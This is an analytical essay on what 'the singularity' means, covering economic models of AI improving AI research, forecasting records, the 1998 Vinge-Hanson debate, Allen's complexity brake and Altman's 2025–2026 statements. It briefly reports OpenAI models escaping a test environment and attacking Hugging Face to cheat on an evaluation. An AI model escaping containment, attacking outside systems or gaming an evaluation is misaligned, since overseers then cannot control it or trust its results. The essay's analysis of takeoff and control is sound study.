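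A technology can progress quickly while the economy progresses slowly. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the money spent on research. If that is right, a research budget that doubles every decade yields the same number of first-rate findings each decade. The core claim about technology in general needs evidence from output, and productivity data had not provided it by late 2026.

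### A rising share and the strength of the loop

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the estimate is even roughly right, machines were doing some of the work that an intelligence explosion requires, but it doesn't follow that each improvement in AI would speed up the next enough to cause one.

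If people do as much research as before and Claude's work adds to it, with Claude leading 26% of the total, then people lead the other 74%. The total is therefore 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what people would do alone. This makes research at most 35% faster, since some of Claude's work may be less valuable. If Claude's share then stayed at 26%, the speedup would stay the same.

A runaway depends on whether the better models that come out of this research speed up the next round by enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much computing power to train. Let C be the ability of the resulting AI. Progress in A speeds up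 by itself, with staff and computing power fixed, if

(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on new discoveries) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of what researchers already know. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The product is the new loop, in which better algorithms make better AI and better AI finds more algorithms. If the first term is 0.6, the product has to be more than 0.4 for the sum to exceed 1. The sum corresponds to the exponent φ in the growth equation, so this threshold is slightly stricter than Yudkowsky's more-than-one condition, which steady exponential growth already satisfies.

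Cunningham and colleagues then roughly calculate that meeting the condition would require each extra point on the ECI to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. At that rate, AI has to gain eight points to double research productivity, whereas meeting the condition would require doubling it within five points.

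On these figures, the loop was not yet self-sustaining in 2026, although it was getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They know least about the link from better AI to faster discovery, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a similar condition that shows more clearly why the share of work is the wrong measure. His reproduction number for AI research is

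R = χa/σ

where a is how much a small advance in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the advance makes further progress. Suppose an advance could raise productivity by 10%, 60% of the gain survives, and the remaining problems become 8% harder. R is then 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, and the effect dies out. If the laboratory improves its testing so that 90% of the gain survives, R rises to about 1.13 and the effect grows from one generation to the next, even though the AI is no cleverer. People could be doing much of the work in either case.

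Speed is also an unreliable sign of whether R, the reproduction number, exceeds 1. A company can make fast progress with R below 1 by buying more chips or hiring more people. R can also pass 1 without anyone noticing. With R at 1.13 and six months between generations, the extra progress from an advance would take at least three years to double. Measurements at a single company may miss the threshold because companies learn from each other. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's, the combined R is 1.1.

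### What the companies would have to measure

The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes mostly from AI companies and METR. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR believed that AI had driven much of Anthropic's recent acceleration but had no decisive evidence for this.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because the agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models show one similar speedup about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic was later to adopt the same kind of training on a large scale.

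The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method would raise the speed once, and progress would then continue at a steady pace, as OpenAI's did after its break. A strengthening loop would make progress speed up again with later generations. By late 2026 each company had had only one break, so it was too early to tell which explanation was right.

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers also differ. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

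How much research gains from faster coding depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose programming is a third of the work. If every project needs a fixed amount of code, writing it eight times as fast makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. If researchers can use the extra code to save on other work, a standard economic formula gives a speedup of two, the cube root of eight. Even that may be too high, because working code isn't always worth keeping. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

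The parts of research that require judgement may hold back the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR test in which models designed new evaluations for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Yet the length of the tasks that the best models could complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling every four months. If judgement doesn't improve at a similar rate, a growing share of the remaining work will be work that machines do badly.

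The most direct evidence would come from measuring how many times software progress doubles for each doubling of research effort, a return that Davidson and colleagues could only estimate roughly in 2025. Davidson (2026) calls this return r and shows in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a company could easily misjudge whether it is above or below the threshold of 1. Some new algorithms help only when training runs are large, and part of their measured benefit comes from the extra computing power that companies keep buying, whereas computing power would stay almost fixed in a software explosion.

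In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company's 2026 algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 algorithms in a larger training run, but only 2.5 times as efficient in a run of the old size. If the company also tripled its research effort that year, comparing the growth rates gives an r of about 1.1 in the first case and 0.83 in the second, so the choice of test decides whether the result is above or below the threshold. Davidson guesses that the real bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before they have scaled up much. Outsiders can't check this until the companies publish the figures.

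Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the same efficiency data, the split of their research spending between people, data and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The share of advances is more useful than the share of work that AI leads, because AI could lead a quarter of the work and produce very few of the advances.

Flat productivity in the wider economy isn't evidence against a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs need. Narrow abilities could improve at an accelerating rate for some time before anyone noticed a difference in a factory or hospital.

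### Forecasts that were too slow

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more optimistic about progress than most, predicted a top score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September.

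These errors are large, but they don't show that the period was impossible to forecast. Forecasts that are consistently too slow still contain information because we can correct them, just as we can predict when a friend will arrive if they always take half the time they say. If the future were impossible to forecast, the errors would follow no usable pattern, and people who knew more about AI would forecast no better than anyone else.

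In Todd's results, the public and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders came closest but were slightly too optimistic. Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped, but company leaders also have inside information and some control over the outcome, and people who always predict fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast. All the forecasts also covered the same 18 months, so they amount to something like one test of whether AI would speed up, rather than many.

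The event horizon claim is about a world with minds smarter than ours, while these forecasts were about revenue and test scores in a world that people still ran. Even perfectly accurate forecasts would not have refuted Vinge, who himself forecast a date for the arrival of such minds. Inaccurate forecasts don't support him much either, because people also failed to foresee when world population growth would slow, and no superhuman mind was involved in that.

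Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's loss data comes closer to the claim. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes him as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A laboratory may forecast its next model's loss quite accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do. OpenAI had only just published this particular scale, so outsiders couldn't have used it to make predictions, but the general point doesn't depend on the scale. This limit applies to what people can foresee about systems they build themselves, while Vinge's would apply later, when the systems made the important choices.

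Laboratories could begin to test that limit as AI takes over more of their research. They could ask staff to predict, months ahead, which projects the models will choose and how much progress will result. If staff got worse at predicting the projects but stayed good at predicting the progress, that would match what we know from chess. If both kinds of prediction became no better than chance, that would be evidence for the strong claim.

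The table lists observations that would help or hurt each claim, in its core and strong forms.

| Claim | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change, core | Growth rates rise in many fields and in output per hour | AI spreads through the economy for twenty years and output per hour still grows by about 2% a year |
| Accelerating change, strong | A curve that someone published in advance gives the right dates for several later inventions | The trend bends abruptly, and forecasters have to draw a new curve afterwards |
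| Intelligence explosion, core | Research teams with the newest AI make more discoveries than similar teams with older AI | The two groups of teams discover about the same amount |
| Intelligence explosion, strong | With staff and computing power fixed, each generation of AI brings at least as large a percentage gain as the last, in no more time | Gains shrink from one generation to the next even when AI does nearly all the research |
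| Event horizon, core | Good forecasters do much worse once AI makes the important decisions | Their scores hardly change |
| Event horizon, strong | No forecast about a world with superhuman minds does better than chance, even on broad outcomes | People regularly predict broad outcomes in such a world |

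## Refutations aimed at a different claim

Evidence against one claim about the singularity often leads people to reject all of them. In the discussion under *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, one reader recalls first finding the idea in something like Wikipedia's list of pseudosciences. The article about it was full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, so the reader dismissed all the related ideas, while still believing that people could build AI and that its effects would be profound. Distrusting the graphs may have been reasonable, but Good and Vinge had started from much the same belief about AI that this reader still held. Specialists have similarly talked past one another, beginning with the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea.

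### Hanson's test of Vinge's growth claim

Vinge did make a claim about growth. He wrote in the 1993 essay that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, "that progress will be much more rapid", reasoning by analogy with evolution that faster simulations would speed up progress. Hanson quoted the claim in a message of 7 September 1998. He took it to mean that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved, and he tested it against economic history. Growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains had not become any faster. Computers had then become vastly faster, but growth had hardly changed.

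Finney (1998) replied that growth has many causes, so powerful computers could still add to it, and that there might not yet be enough computing power to matter. If total computing power kept growing at its existing pace, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the total would double only about every two years. That growth of about 41% a year would be extraordinary for an economy, but he took Vinge to expect, within a few years, the kind of change that most people would allow for over a billion years.

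The history Hanson cites refutes his paraphrase of Vinge, but the paraphrase is broader than Vinge's sentence, which was about a time when superhuman minds drive progress. In the century Hanson used as evidence, computers did calculations for people who chose the problems and judged the results. That history shows that faster tools alone need not speed up an economy much, but it leaves open what would happen if computers also chose the problems and judged the results.

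Hanson was trying to keep the discussion on Vinge's claim. He complained on 11 September that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He ignored Bostrom's scenario of people copying their minds into computers because he believed Vinge had disavowed it. Yudkowsky objected that Vinge's idea was too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model with assumptions others could challenge. Hanson said he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity", which Vinge had noticed rather than invented.

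In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that if the singularity came through improvements to human brains, his own detailed description of a self-improving AI would be irrelevant, however rational it had seemed. The drawback of this attitude is that refuting his description would then show nothing about Earth's singularity, because the term would refer to whatever happened instead.

Vinge wrote to the list on 16 September and repeated his two modest claims, that superhuman minds may be near and that they would make progress harder to understand. He added that these claims left the form of the world afterwards completely open. Hanson had taken Vinge's view to exclude Bostrom's scenario. Vinge said he didn't think he had ruled it out, though he allowed that Hanson might know his past statements better than he did.

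Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle". He now thought Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He compared Vinge to Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology. Drexler had written extensively about it but, as far as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his dramatic opinions about how soon it would come.

Hanson argued fairly well against the growth claim in the 1993 essay. He showed that a simple link between processor speed and growth doesn't fit history, and Vinge didn't offer a better one. But the growth figures aren't evidence against the two claims that Vinge was prepared to defend, because superhuman minds could arrive, and be very hard to understand, while the economy kept growing by 3% a year.

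Hanson was less fair when he complained that Vinge would not elaborate. In his replies to the symposium, Vinge had described signs to watch for. He imagined a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same amount of effectiveness, and attempts at very large systems would keep failing. He didn't claim that this was true, but he suggested how we might tell. If programmers kept to deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to nondeterministic, more biological methods for very powerful machines, the singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

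Today's large neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out rule by rule, fit that description quite well, although they came to dominate somewhat later than Vinge expected. This is a sign that superhuman minds may arrive, but Hanson had asked how fast the world would change afterwards, and Vinge offered little more than an analogy with evolution in reply.

### The complexity brake

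In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* (Allen and Greaves 2011). They describe the singularity as a tipping point at which ever smarter machines outrun all human capabilities, and after which nobody can predict the human future. They attribute this view to both Vinge and Kurzweil, and add that under it we can't "even rationally guess" how our lives would change. That is close to Vinge's strongest wording, but Kurzweil thinks we can draw conclusions about life after 2045.

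Allen and Greaves describe an event horizon, but then argue about a date, concluding that we will not have human-level AI by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reason that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch.

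Their main reason is what they call the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find among its neurons, so understanding its structure gets harder as we learn more. Even a detailed map of the brain would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated without knowing how its parts work together as well as its anatomy.

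In *Kurzweil responds*, dated 19 October, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil also disputed the brake itself, arguing that the brain can't contain more design information than the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression, so it must repeat the same patterns many times. He denied that software lags behind hardware, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

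The genome argument weakens the case for the complexity brake but doesn't refute it. A short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and an adult brain also holds a lifetime of learning that is not in the genome. The planning problem shows that software can improve quickly when researchers know exactly what they want it to do, but Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone knew this about intelligence.

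A less famous reply, Cannon's *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), came closer to the weak point by arguing that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Somebody would still have to measure how the parts behave, as the example of the bird shows, but that takes less than a theory of cognition. Developers of language models took the remaining route and trained a new kind of system. By 2026 those systems were doing part of the work of AI research, and nobody had needed a detailed scientific understanding of the brain to build them.

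If the brake were as strong as Allen and Greaves believed, it would delay the first human-level machine, which would seriously undermine Kurzweil's dates and Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. But the event horizon and the intelligence explosion are claims about what follows once such machines exist, so a delay of a century would not affect either claim. Allen and Greaves seem to accept this, since they suppose that "this kind of singularity might one day occur".

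Even if each advance takes more research than the last, progress could speed up once machines do the research, provided their productivity grows faster than the amount of research needed. Suppose each stage of progress needs 50% more research than the one before, and the first takes a year. With a fixed human staff, the tenth stage takes about 38 years. With machines doing the research, it takes just under seven months if each stage makes them 60% more productive, and nearly two years if the gain is only 40%.

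The work gets harder at the same rate in all three cases. Allen and Greaves argued that understanding gets harder, but an argument against an intelligence explosion also needs a reason to think that machines would not improve fast enough to compensate. The work might also change, because researchers improving an existing machine can study that machine instead of the brain, and they can copy, stop and alter it at will.

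### Altman's three positions

Within eighteen months, Sam Altman said that we were past the event horizon, in the singularity, and about to enter it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Past Vinge's horizon, minds greater than ours would already exist, but Altman wrote in the next sentence that humanity was only "close to building digital superintelligence". He forecast systems with novel insights for 2026 and, less firmly, robots that work in the physical world for 2027. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is "one smooth curve".

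Nearly all of this fits something close to the strong form of accelerating change. Altman did mention a feedback loop in which AI tools help researchers build better AI, but he called it only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) nevertheless took his event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman may have meant a point of no return, since nothing that crosses a black hole's horizon can come back. That reading suits "the takeoff has started" well, but people may be unable to stop a process and still be able to foresee its results.

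*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman told the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, Altman described a continuing exponential curve with no single point of ignition, and a decisive period in which it might still go in very different directions. This is the accelerating-change meaning again, and it makes sense to say we are "in" the singularity if the singularity is a period, as it was for Kurzweil in 2005.

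News reports gave Altman's sentence other meanings. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* described it as the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity hadn't arrived, because the models had not set their own goals or sustained themselves, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is a sensible test of whether people have lost control of AI, but Altman's curve could keep rising even if every model did what people asked.

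By December, Altman was describing the singularity as still to come. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on a podcast released on 6 December, he agreed with "the SF crowd" that we are "on the eve of the singularity". This time he talked mostly about prediction. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026, in *Newsweek*) reports that he wanted governments to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions". He was not very confident that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) would go well for people. The December remark therefore fits the event horizon claim, with an intelligence explosion as what might take us past the horizon.

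According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, Altman's evidence was his own impression of how far ahead people can predict. He said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025, but that he now can't judge what 2029 will be like. This is hard to reconcile with his 2025 essay, in which he wrote that anyone who heard in 2020 what AI would be like five years later would probably have thought it crazy. If so, people in 2020 were already poor at predicting five years ahead.

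His three statements are compatible if he meant that acceleration has begun but full self-improvement has not. But he used one word for both, so listeners had to work out the difference. He also told the hosts that the limits need not last forever, because people will get smarter. On that view, the horizon moves with the observer, as Michael Lorrey argued in 1998.

### Fixed weights and successors

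Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney answered the July remark in *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). They write that the term "has a precise meaning", which they credit to Vinge's 1993 essay. In a singularity, they say, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, accelerating so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control it. They conclude that a singularity requires both repeated self-improvement and intelligence above the human level, and that OpenAI's models have neither.

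Vinge defined the singularity as the point where our models must be discarded. He wrote about a runaway and a loss of control, but he also allowed for routes without any self-improving machine, such as technology that makes people smarter. His runaway also works differently from the one Riemer and Peter describe. In the passage that Hanson quoted, progress involves "the creation of still more intelligent entities", and an entity can create another without altering itself. Vinge didn't mention self-improvement in either of the two claims he defended in 1998. Riemer and Peter fairly summarize one strand of the essay, but Vinge never gave the term the precise meaning they attribute to him.

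Their main evidence is that a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, stay fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack, so making it smarter would take another training run. For models of this kind, that rules out one version of an intelligence explosion, in which a single running system keeps rewriting itself.

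Fixed weights don't stop a model from helping to build its successor. Damien Sullivan pointed out on the Extropians' list that a finished computer chip can't change its own circuits, but engineers use it to design a faster one. Similarly, a model with fixed weights can write training code, suggest experiments and prepare data for a new model with different weights. Good's argument requires only a machine that designs better machines. The loop would run through a series of models, and its strength would depend on how much each contributed to the next. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026 suggests that this contribution was already more than trivial.

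Fixed weights do slow the loop down. If every round needs a training run of several months, a takeoff within Vinge's hundred hours would have to happen some other way. For example, an AI agent could become more capable without any change to its weights by rewriting the program around its model, such as its tools or its method of checking its own work. A year before Riemer and Peter wrote, Fortune had reported on AI systems that modify their own code. Nobody knows how far such changes can go before the agent needs a better model. Fixed weights are therefore a good reason to doubt a very fast takeoff with today's methods, but not a good reason to conclude that the loop doesn't exist.

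Riemer and Peter's argument also misses Altman's claim in another way. He had already written in 2025 that AI tools for researchers are not the same as an AI that updates its own code autonomously. Their argument works better against the meaning ABC News gave his sentence than against the exponential curve he described. To refute the curve, they would have needed measurements of progress, such as the flat productivity figures.

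### When defenders change their claim

When a refutation misses its target, the critic is not always at fault, because defenders sometimes change their claim. On 18 September 1998, Yudkowsky gave up the halving argument under Hanson's criticism and asked whether Hanson would accept that the world in a million or a billion years would look to us as if it had gone through a singularity, "Just in terms of unknowability, not in terms of speed". Hanson had granted something very similar eleven days earlier, but this claim about unknowability has no bearing on the halving argument, which is entirely about speed.

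Yudkowsky returned to the subject of speed, citing positive feedback and the advances he expected in nanotechnology. But he wrote that he ultimately believed in the singularity because he thought he personally could bring it about. With as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he expected to build an intelligence with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Hanson had no way to check Yudkowsky's confidence in himself, whereas he had been able to check the halving argument against the history of computing.

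Kurzweil changed the subject in a similar way. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued in "The Singularity Is Always Near" that an exponential curve seems about to shoot upward whatever date we view it from. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past, and not to a point of infinity. He had already used that image in his book, so he didn't invent it to rebut Kelly. But the image gives no reason to prefer 2045 to 2030 or 2080, so it doesn't answer Kelly's objection to the date.

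It is reasonable to replace a claim with a better one, and Vinge's mild wording was easier to defend than his strong one. The mistake is to defend the safer claim while keeping conclusions that depend on the abandoned one. Altman, for example, could fairly answer Riemer and Peter by saying that he only ever meant a smooth curve. But a smooth curve would not by itself justify the limits on self-improvement that he called for in December. To justify those, he would have to defend the claim about self-improvement.

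### How to read such a dispute

1. Find the sentence that the defender actually published, with its date, and rewrite it without the word "singularity". Altman's remark in July might become "AI is improving exponentially, and the next few years will decide where that leads".
2. Rewrite the sentence that the critic rejects in the same way, and don't rely on a headline or a reporter's definition for either one.
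3. If the sentences differ, ask whether refuting one makes the other less likely. The objection that infinity is unphysical removes only a forecast of infinity. Thorstad's figures on research productivity count against an intelligence explosion, but hardly affect whether we could understand a superhuman mind.
4. Check who was doing the research in the period the evidence covers. A record of human researchers can suggest how quickly problems get harder, but not how quickly machines will get better at solving them.
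5. Read the defender's next reply. If it supports only a weaker claim, cross out every date, speed and policy that depended on the stronger one.
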